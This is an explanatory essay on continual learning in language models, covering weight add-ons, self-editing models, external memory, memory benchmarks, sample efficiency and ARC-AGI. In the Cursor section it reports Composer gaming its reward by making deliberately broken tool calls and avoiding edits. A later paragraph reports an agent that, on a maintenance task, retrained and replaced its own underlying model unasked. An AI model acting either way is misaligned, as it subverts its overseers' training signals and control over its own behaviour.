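$W$ is a frozen grid of weights, and $B$ and $A$, the add-on, are two thin grids whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the add-on contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing it restores the old model exactly. But something has to choose the right add-on for each situation, and skills in separate add-ons don't build on each other as a person's skills do.

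*SPRInG* (2026) gives each user of a language model an add-on and updates it only when the user's preferences appear to have drifted. This worked 8.0% better than updating on every interaction. Combining the add-on with text retrieved from the user's history improved results by up to a further 23.2%, so even a system designed to learn in its weights benefited substantially from stored text.

Test-time training uses the same kind of update for a single problem. Given a puzzle with three solved examples, the system makes more examples by rotating and flipping them, trains on these for a few steps, and then answers. The weight changes are normally temporary, so the system retains nothing from the puzzle.

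### Models that write their own training data

In all these methods, people decide what the model trains on. SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leaves part of that decision to the model. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. The system uses the passage and the self-edit to train a LoRA add-on, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it again. Self-edits that lead to better answers earn a reward, and the model learns to write more like them.

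The researchers tried this on a model with 7 billion weights and passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset.

| Training data | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
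| Passage and the model's own implications, after reward training (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, although the model understands such passages well when they are in its input. A person who understands a page usually remembers some of it without further effort. SEAL closes part of this gap, but with 200 passages the benefit of the reward training shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.8, and most of the gain comes from rewriting the text.

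SEAL also learned to configure test-time training for a few easy ARC puzzles, choosing how to vary the examples and how long to train. A model with 1 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles from the examples in its input alone. When it chose its own training configuration, it succeeded in 20% of attempts before reward training and 72.5% (29 of 40) after. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the puzzles were selected to be solvable with a hand-tuned configuration.

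When the model worked through a series of passages, each new self-edit made it forget more of the earlier passages. The method is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. Every passage also needs questions with known answers, which everyday experience doesn't supply. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while it still has the passage.

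*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan et al., 2026) goes further, with a model that changes its weights without gradient descent. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, describes the main experiment. An open model with 27 billion weights had access to those weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. It found an internal pattern that distinguished its finished answers from those that had run out of tokens, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points, and a second, independent session also brought a significant gain. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title as the paper, adds that models could repair a deliberately damaged copy of themselves, and that larger models did better. He thinks the paper may mark a turning point. The method is certainly a new way of changing a network,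 but the edit Faisal describes seems to have corrected a tendency to run past the token limit, which falls well short of learning a new trade.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) propose changing the network itself. They compare a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. In their analysis, a transformer's parts update at two extreme rates. The attention layers take in every new token, while the feedforward layers, which hold most of the model's long-term knowledge, never change after training.

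Their model, Hope, fills in the range between these extremes. One block of weights might update after every few tokens, another after every few thousand, and a third after every few million. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget. Slower blocks retain knowledge longer and can partly restore what a fast block has lost. Hope also learns part of its own update rule. The researchers tested it on learning a new language, recognizing a growing number of classes, answering questions about an unfamiliar body of text, and standard language tasks. They report promising results but present the work as a proof of concept. If it also works in large models used for months, it would be a stronger candidate for a new technique than replay or add-on weights, which recombine familiar methods.

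### Storing a fact and using it

A model can store a new fact without inferring what follows from it. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that has memorized that the clothing chain H&M left Russia but still recommends shopping at H&M in Moscow. Testing only whether the model recalls that H&M left Russia would not reveal this failure.

ImprintBench, introduced in *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, tests for such failures using news events, changes to open-source software, and users' evolving preferences. Besides checking whether a system has acquired a fact, it checks whether the system:

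- replaces an outdated belief
- understands an indirect reference to the new fact
- combines the fact with older knowledge
- brings it up when it is relevant but nobody has asked about it
- recognizes what it still doesn't know

Systems that trained on the new information and systems that retrieved it from storage both failed in systematic ways. So putting knowledge into the weights isn't enough for a system to use it as flexibly as people use what they learn.

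*Continual Learning*, a commentary on the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that nobody can forecast progress here because there is no curve to extrapolate. More measurements exist now, but they come from different tests and mostly from small models, so the argument still partly holds.

### A new model every five hours

As of late 2026, no widely used general assistant appears to update its own weights while in use. Developers still usually release models with frozen weights, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026). The closest exception is Cursor, which makes a code editor.

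Cursor's Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company learns from which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and staying silent 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

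$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so showing it pays only when $p$ is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted those it made 28% more often.

The company now does the same for Composer, its coding agent. Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result and releases it if nothing important has become worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

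Learning from live users also gives a model new ways to hack its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward.

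The company's engineers run the process that updates Composer, and everyone gets the same new version. If a programmer corrects Composer, her correction becomes a tiny part of a very large and noisy average, so Composer may well make the same mistake for her the next day. Still, this is a kind of continual learning in a commercial product, and it uses only existing learning methods.

### Why developers freeze their models

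Cost is one reason. Dohare and colleagues note that developers often add a lot of new data by training a new network from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. Small updates are much cheaper, and for those the harder problem may be testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification". A released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals that apply to one exact set of weights, so an update makes them out of date. The paper proposes a way to learn that leaves the released file unchanged, but if the model's answers change, a careful reviewer would presumably still want to retest it.

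Ideally, developers could tell what a model has learned directly from the change in its weights. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a model to describe weight updates in words. Even with 100 attempts per update, this model succeeded for only 2% of updates that added knowledge and 16% of those that changed behavior. Developers therefore have to rely on testing the updated model's behavior, and no set of tests covers everything.

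Training also raises privacy concerns, because it can leave information in the weights that someone can later recover. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) demonstrated this in experiments with a coding agent. The agent was given a routine maintenance task but, without being told to, retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of itself. Such training could also remove the model's learned refusals. A company that lets a model learn from each customer would have to keep one customer's secrets and bad influence from reaching another.

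### A world too big to finish learning

According to the big world hypothesis, associated with Richard Sutton and his colleagues, a model can never learn everything it needs, which makes these problems harder to avoid. The world contains far more detail than any network can store, including other agents just as complex. Any network can therefore only approximate the world, and it will do better if it keeps fitting the approximation to its present surroundings. Sutton's OaK design for a continually learning agent starts from this idea.

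Suppose the right value for the weight in the one-weight network is 1 in some months and 3 in others, and nothing in the input indicates which. The best fixed weight is 2, which always has a loss of 1. A weight that keeps adjusting to the target has almost no loss except just after each change. Forgetting ruined the network's performance on task A earlier, but it does little harm here as long as the network can relearn quickly.

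An agent can also adapt by remembering recent events. If a network's input includes what happened last week, it can infer the month without changing its weights. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a simulated world that agents can see only in part. The agents lost plasticity and the known remedies helped, but building a better internal summary of what they had seen helped most. Even so, a version with an endless stream of new tasks exposed clear limits in current agents. These results support the hypothesis that learning must continue, but not the stronger claim that it must always happen in the weights.

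The opposing view, that developers can simply retrain often enough, seems right for changes that affect everyone, such as news or a new version of a programming language. One training run serves all users, and Cursor's five-hour cycle is already faster than most people keep up with their field. The view is much weaker for knowledge specific to one workplace. A new employee learns which client hates phone calls and which test fails even when the code is correct, and the next shared model is unlikely to include either fact. To learn such things, a system would need either separate weights for each workplace, which would create testing and privacy problems, or notes stored outside the weights.

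## Memory kept outside the weights

Every form of external memory stores a record of past experience outside the network and later returns part of it to the model as input. For example, a scaffold can store a one-line note that a client hates phone calls and add it to the model's input before every job. The model can then act on the note with no change to its weights.

The idea dates back to at least 2023, when the agent in *CLIN*, built on a frozen language model, kept a written memory as it repeatedly attempted tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world. It outscored Reflexion, an earlier agent that reviewed its own attempts, by 23 points.

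### From full transcripts to skill files

The simplest memory is the complete transcript of everything the agent has done. It loses nothing until it outgrows the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Recent models search long inputs well. On a test of finding eight items hidden in a long text, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% with inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The drawback is the cost of rereading the transcript for every job. If each of 40 jobs adds 10,000 tokens, the model reads 10,000 tokens for the first job and 400,000 for the last. The total is 8.2 million, about 20 times as many as if it had started every job afresh. Caching reduces the cost of rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

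To stay within the limit, many agents use compaction, which replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. The summary keeps the main events but drops details that seemed unimportant at the time, such as the fact that one database table lists prices in cents. Agents can still work through very long tasks with compaction. Early testers at Latent Space, an AI engineering publication, found that GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread, far more than a million-token window can hold.

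A retrieval system keeps its records in a searchable store of any size and fetches the few that seem most relevant to the current request. It may miss a useful record that doesn't resemble the request. For example, a request to tell the Leeds office about a delay might not bring up a note that Anna Bell hates phone calls, even if she runs that office.

The model can also write notes for itself. A skill file is a note that contains a procedure, such as the steps for preparing a monthly report. Notes can state a general lesson drawn from many events, which the model would have to work out again each time from a raw transcript. But the model has to judge what is worth writing down, and a wrong note can mislead it in every later session. Anthropic's *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents* describes a partial remedy called "dreaming", a process that checks and adds to an agent's memory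 between sessions.

Memory of this kind can greatly improve a model's performance. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's default setup, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

### Six jobs with hidden structure

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience makes a system better at a job, whereas many tests of memory check only whether a system can recall something. It has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems that share some hidden structure. The similarly named CL-bench, by Tencent and Fudan University, instead measures whether a model can learn from a text supplied with the question, as Epoch AI explains.

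| Task | Length | What a system can discover | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Matching the true map of channels |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where the code and tests are in two projects | Fixing each bug in few steps |
| Disease studies | 20 reports | Which factors affect survival across five studies | Beating a simple average |
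| Database questions | 40 questions | Odd names, units and gaps in the tables | Answering with few exploratory queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit |
| Furniture sales | 12 forecasts | Growth rates by product and city | Accurate forecasts |

The researchers designed the hidden structure so that a model couldn't know it from pretraining. In the database, for example, electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars, and the column names are obscure abbreviations. Two or three experts in each field reviewed the task. A system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct answer earns 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, so it is worth 0.60 after six queries and 0.87 after two.

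A strong model could score well here without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system both with its history and with its memory wiped before every problem, and calculated the normalized gain:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards with and without history, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. If a system averages 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is $0.15/0.60 = 0.25$, which means that using history closed a quarter of the gap to the maximum. A negative gain means that using history lowered the average reward.

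Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory. These are the ones that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4:

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Compaction (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
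| Full transcript | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Compaction (Codex) | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

The plain transcript with Sonnet had the largest gain of all twelve. The paper concludes that simple context works better than dedicated memory systems. The results support this for the notepads and the playbook, but less clearly for retrieval. Mem0 gained as much as the full transcript with the same model, although its final rewards were lower. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 points either way for GPT-5.4's transcript.

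The online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives somewhat different figures. Sonnet's transcript and Claude Code tie for the largest gain at 24.1%, and GPT-5.4's notepad gains 15.6%, twice what the paper reports, so small differences in rank mean little. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, from April. It also had no human scores, though Snorkel AI says it is collecting some, so nobody can yet tell how far a gain of 25% falls short of a person's.

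The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In radio monitoring, GPT-5.4's overlap with the true channel map rose from 0.22 without history to 0.51 with the full transcript. In the database task, Claude Code went from 0.21 to 0.55. These two tasks largely reward remembering facts, whereas poker requires a player to work out an opponent's habits and exploit them. Over 120 hands, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the game's unit of betting) without history and 340 with it. An expert who knew the opponents' strategies would have won about 1,139. With the notepad, Sonnet won only 115, nearly two-thirds less than without history. Software repair fits this pattern less well, because it also involves remembering facts, such as where a file is, yet most systems gained little there.

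### Holding on to old beliefs

After question 20 of the database task, a migration adds a column with updated prices for electronics products but leaves the old column in place. A query that worked before the migration still runs, but now returns the wrong number. Asawa and colleagues describe a common failure in which systems keep relying on early false assumptions even after feedback that their answers are wrong.

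An agent forecasting furniture sales failed in the opposite way. After one round of feedback, it concluded that it had overpredicted sales of a king-size bed in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year for five years. After the next round, it concluded that it had underpredicted them, and forecast growth of 16% a year, from 321 to 580, over nearly the same years.

A simple rule for revising a belief helps to explain why both failures can occur:

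$$b \leftarrow b + k\,(x - b)$$

A learner can update a belief $b$ after a new observation $x$ by replacing it with $b + k(x - b)$, where $k$ sets how far the belief moves toward the observation. Suppose it believes that sales grow 8% a year and then sees a year with 2% growth. With $k = 0.9$ the new estimate is 2.6%, and with $k = 0.1$ it is 7.4%. No fixed $k$ works in every case, because 0.9 overreacts if the bad year was a fluke and 0.1 adjusts far too slowly if the market has changed. A good learner has to judge whether the change is temporary or lasting, and a larger store of memories doesn't supply that judgment.

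In the disease studies, an agent failed to use what it had already seen. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The variables that defined 28 of these groups were missing from the current study but had been included in earlier ones. The agent decided that the 28 groups came from some other study and "don't apply here", and it submitted the same three numbers for all of them and scored almost nothing.

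The researchers also split each gain between the first problem after a change in the environment and all later problems. Sonnet's notepad did best on the first problems, where only older lessons can help, while full transcripts and Claude Code did best on the later ones, once there was fresh feedback. GPT-5.4 with a full transcript had almost no gain on the first problems. The split is only a rough guide because very few problems come right after a change (2 of the 40 database questions, for instance), but it suggests that notes carry lessons across a change better than the overall ranking implies.

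### Practice at an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI tests learning on a single long task, which is part of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known game played almost entirely with cards. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in this part, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models play it repeatedly and may keep notes, and they are told that only the last few playthroughs count.

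Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes. They lost an average of 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, the game's version of damage, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also experimented very little. Every model used one type of deck for at least half of its practice games, even though the best decks allow perhaps twice the score of the worst.

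This changed within about three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now compares a model's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score in a run of only two playthroughs. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, practice raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by five objectives in one setting, and other leading models' scores by two to three. Epoch AI reported that month that GPT-6 Astra achieved perfect scores in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Leading models now score above the median of the people who took part under similar conditions.

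Frozen models can now improve with practice, at least in this game, but the improvement seems to level off early. Epoch AI dropped its runs of 18 playthroughs because the extra practice had little effect, whereas a person may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI says that more capable models have since taken better notes.

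Results from the game also suggest that longer transcripts are not always better. Four of five models scored at least slightly higher when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the limit of their context windows. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier compaction, a difference of nearly three objectives, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes another case where organization helped. The agents began to win that card game after researchers replaced the growing log with five separate layers of memory.

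### When a written skill helps

An agent that writes its own skill files might build up something like professional expertise from its experience. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks each in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks get harder, and later ones can draw on skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent receives feedback and may add to or revise its skill files.

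Experience usually helped. In three of the fields, the researchers also tested two models with their transcript and feedback but no skill files. The average score was 0.469 with no memory, 0.585 with the transcript and feedback, and 0.582 when skill files were added. Skill files helped when a task had one exact answer or a fixed procedure, but tended to hurt on open-ended tasks, perhaps because the agent followed its earlier solutions too closely.

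Some of the improvement may reflect only shallow learning. On healthcare questions with one short correct answer, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% to 86%, both with and without skill files. A jump that large could partly come from discovering the format the grader accepts. The weaker GPT-4o wrote more skill files than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less, because many applied to only one task.

A lesson from one kind of task can also hurt performance on another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, studied an agent that repairs code. When it used the same stored instructions for every type of task, it did slightly worse on average than an agent that never updated its memory. Keeping separate instructions for each type raised its score by 0.063, which put it 0.055 above the agent without updates. The interference resembles catastrophic forgetting.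 Separating the instructions has the same drawback as separate add-on weights, because a lesson stored for one type of task can't help with another.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that the order and choice of tasks strongly affect such results. They built sequences in which later tasks could reuse solutions or evidence from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary sequences that didn't guarantee such reuse. The sequences built for reuse revealed clear differences between memory designs, but on the ordinary ones memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. Real work probably often resembles the ordinary sequences.

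### Could good notes replace learning in the weights?

There is a serious case for keeping what a model learns in notes outside its weights. A frozen model that can read, write and run programs can follow any procedure someone can write down, and it can improve the procedure after each attempt. A fact needs to appear only once to go into a note. In the SEAL experiments, by contrast, training on a passage alone taught the model almost nothing. People can also read, correct or delete a note, and one customer's notes can stay out of another's sessions. For facts about a workplace, notes are clearly the better tool today.

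Practiced skill is harder to put into words. Epoch AI tested this fairly directly by giving models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, but they remained well below the expert. A later guide with explicit step-by-step instructions helped more. This fits the idea that notes work better for situations their writer foresaw than for judgments a player has to make afresh every turn.

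Capacity is part of the reason. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a context of a million tokens holds at most about 2 megabytes. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights, which take up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A store of notes can be much larger than the context, but the model can use only the part it has read into its context at one time. MuZero's training gradually built the results of its searches into its weights. A model with frozen weights can write down a good move it found after an hour of thought, but it may need another hour if the next position is slightly different.

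Defenders of notes can reply that a model rarely starts from nothing. A programmer who knows ten languages can learn an eleventh from its manual, because the new skill is mostly a small correction to old ones. The disagreement is then about how much of what people learn at work is a small correction. Much of office work probably fits that description, but learning to hear the tones of an unfamiliar language or to spot a faint fracture on an X-ray probably doesn't, since people learn those skills from very many examples and can't fully explain them afterward.

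New concepts fall somewhere in between. In Slay the Spire 2, an effect named "doom" kills an enemy at the end of its turn, after it has attacked. That one sentence defines it, yet *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, by ndwang, describes a trial in which an older Claude model kept getting the timing wrong. The model sometimes expressed confusion, but it never recorded this in its notes or set up a test to resolve it. A lack of storage didn't cause this failure, and a method for updating the weights would not by itself have fixed it. A concept with no short definition in familiar terms would be harder to keep in notes, because the model would have to reconstruct it from examples every time.

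An agent can also save more than text. In the furniture task, agents could keep programs and fitted statistical models in their workspace from one year to the next. The language model's weights stayed frozen while a small, separate model learned from a growing body of data. An agent that needed to read X-rays could similarly train a separate network and call it as a tool, which would only combine existing methods. But the learned skill would stay in that network, so the language model could use its answers without being able to build on the skill.

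The benchmarks don't yet settle the question, because Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the weights. Their longest sequence also has only 120 problems, so a transcript can hold most of what happened, while an employee's first year produces far more material.

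## Learning from few examples and coping with new problems

How much a system has to store depends partly on how much experience it needs to learn something. A learner is sample-efficient if it reaches a given level of skill from little data or practice. People are sample-efficient. A child who has seen one giraffe at the zoo will usually recognize one in a picture book, and an adult can pick up a new card game in a few hands. Language models can now do something similar with an unfamiliar game, but only after pretraining on far more text than anyone could read.

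### A child's hundred million words

In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears. The two main budgets are 10 million and 100 million words. The larger is roughly what a person has heard by adolescence, or about 21,000 words a day for 13 years.

DeepSeek V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. That is 110,000 times the child's total. Training data of trillions of words is still typical of current models, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026).

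The ratio exaggerates the model's inefficiency in some ways, because the model learns much more from its text than a child does from conversation. No fourteen-year-old can translate between dozens of languages, write code in most programming languages and answer questions about tax law. If a model learned as much as a hundred different specialists, it would have used about 1,100 times as many words per specialist as a child learns from.

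Children also learn from their other senses. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. DeepSeek's tokens, at 17 bits each, come to about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, so by this count the child has taken in nearly four times as much data as the model. But what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes are redundant. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

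Evolution's contribution is harder to account for. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it could hold at most 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. It can't contain the word for "giraffe" in any language, but it could contain a very good learning procedure, which evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find. Counting only the child's 100 million words leaves out this contribution.

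Other differences favor the model. Its text is already divided into words, while a child has to pick words out of continuous sound and spends the same years learning to walk, get dressed and read faces. A fair ratio is hard to estimate, but 110,000 is so large that a good part of the gap would probably remain after any reasonable correction.

The BabyLM results show that learning grammar, at least, doesn't require trillions of words. A common test presents two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys to the car are lost" and "the keys to the car is lost", and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. According to the organizers' report on the first challenge, the winning models outscored models trained on trillions of words.

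*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the best system for language tasks on the 10-million-word budget in the 2025 challenge was a masked language model. Such a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. The winner also changed which words were hidden as training went on. Other strong systems combined filling in hidden words with next-word prediction. The organizers made the 2026 challenge multilingual, as they announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

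These models don't learn quite as a child does. They may go through their text ten times, with no limit on computing. Only 39% of the first edition's training text was developmentally plausible, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) cautions that with so little data, what a model learns depends mostly on its built-in biases, such as its architecture and starting weights. A good score is then weak evidence about children unless someone can show that children have similar biases. The results are more encouraging for building better machines, because a better training exercise can replace some of the data.

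### Inside and outside the training data

Suppose a program fits a straight line to the curve $y = x^2$, using only values of $x$ between 0 and 1. The best line is $y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$, which is never off by more than about 0.17 in that range. At $x = 0.5$ it gives 0.33 instead of 0.25, which may be good enough, but at $x = 10$ it gives 9.8 instead of 100.

Researchers call the first kind of test in-distribution, because the new cases come from the same source as the training data, and the second kind out-of-distribution. Many different rules can fit the training data about equally well but may give completely different predictions for other cases. The network that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law had learned a rule that fit its training data but was wrong.

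A larger training set helps with this in two ways. It may exclude the wrong rules, so that the network learns to square numbers, or it may simply include $x = 10$. A language model is trained on so much text that few questions people think to ask are wholly outside it, so we can't tell from a good answer which of the two happened.

Some problems are new only because they combine familiar parts in a new way. Someone who knows how to "walk twice" and then learns the verb "dax" immediately knows how to "dax twice". In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks have no natural way to guarantee this ability. Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found evidence for this argument when they trained networks on a small command language. Networks that had learned "jump" only on its own almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly.

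### Practice at learning

The same two researchers then trained a network that could do it. They used meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that the learner gets better at picking up new ones. They describe it in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023).

The task uses invented words that stand for colored circles or for operations on them. These are some of the 14 examples that people and the network could study:

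| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| lug | blue |
| wif | green |
| zup | yellow |
| lug fep | blue blue blue |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

A reader can work out from these examples that "fep" means three times, "blicket" puts the first color on both sides of the second, and "kiki" reverses the order. A test question might be "zup fep kiki lug". "Zup fep" is three yellows, and "kiki" puts the blue from "lug" in front, so the answer is blue, yellow, yellow, yellow. The study examples show "zup" only by itself, so nobody can answer by copying them.

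An ordinary network would train on one such language. Lake and Baroni's network trained on about 100,000 episodes, each with newly assigned meanings. In one episode "dax" might be red and in the next it might mean three times. Memorizing the meaning of "dax" was therefore useless, and the only way to lower the loss was to work out the meanings from the examples supplied:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[-\log p_\theta\big(y \mid x, S_T\big)\right]$$

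Here $T$ is a randomly chosen language, $S_T$ its study examples, $x$ a new instruction and $y$ the correct answer. Training changes the weights $\theta$ slowly, over many languages. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the network learns the new language only by processing $S_T$ as part of its input.

People gave the exactly correct answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. GPT-4 did so between 14% and 58% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the task. The network had only 1.4 million weights, so it didn't have to be large to perform this well. Its mistakes also resembled people's, but this is less impressive because the researchers had included typical human mistakes in its training.

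So a standard network can combine familiar parts in new ways, which considerably weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. But it learned to do this for one family of languages. On two established benchmarks, the same method nearly eliminated errors when a familiar word appeared in a new combination, but failed completely on new sentence structures and on outputs longer than any in training. Meta-learning had expanded what counts as in-distribution from one language to a family of languages, but the network still had trouble generalizing outside that family.

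In-context learning in large language models probably comes from the same process, though the episodes occur naturally in ordinary text and nobody arranged them by hand. For example, a contract may define "the Supplier" on its first page and use the term for thirty more, and a worksheet may show two solved problems before an unsolved one. A model predicts the later parts of a document better if it can learn from the earlier ones, so pretraining rewards learning within a single document. OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 in these terms in 2020.

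Experimental evidence supports this account. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained small transformers on sequences of images and labels. In-context learning appeared when the training data had many rare classes and classes tended to recur several times within a sequence. When the data lacked these properties, the networks relied on what they had stored in their weights.

This slightly changes how to interpret the 110,000-fold ratio, because some of those trillions of words teach a language model facts, while others help it learn new things quickly afterward. The model may need fewer examples than a person for a given new task, even though its earlier training required vastly more. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account both the examples needed for the new task and the earlier training.

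### From grid puzzles to games without rules

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are the longest-running record of how machines cope with problems they haven't seen before. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle from 2019, green lines form several closed loops on a black grid, and in the solved examples the inside of every loop is yellow. The solver has to do the same to a new grid. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private evaluation, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 contest.

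Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the set AlexNot was tried on, combines several rules. For example, a key in one corner may assign different colors to shapes with one, two or three holes, and the solver must color every other shape by its number of holes. Between two and ten ordinary people attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that the puzzles can be solved without training, but a typical person might not solve them all.

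ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of colored squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The agent has to find out which square it controls, what the actions do, that patrols are dangerous and what ends the level.

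The benchmark scores how many actions a player needs as well as whether it finishes. Leaving out a cap on the credit for very quick solutions, the score for a completed level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the human baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 scores 64%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that stumbles through in 200 scores 1%. Only actions in the game count. The agent can reason or run programs for as long as it likes between moves, ARC Prize's documentation explains, so the score measures how much experience of the game it needed and not how much thought.

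The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level, but found that this rewarded luck, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It now uses the median among players who completed the level, which makes high scores easier to get. If the second-best player took 14 actions and the median player took 20, an agent that took 28 would now score 51% instead of 25%.

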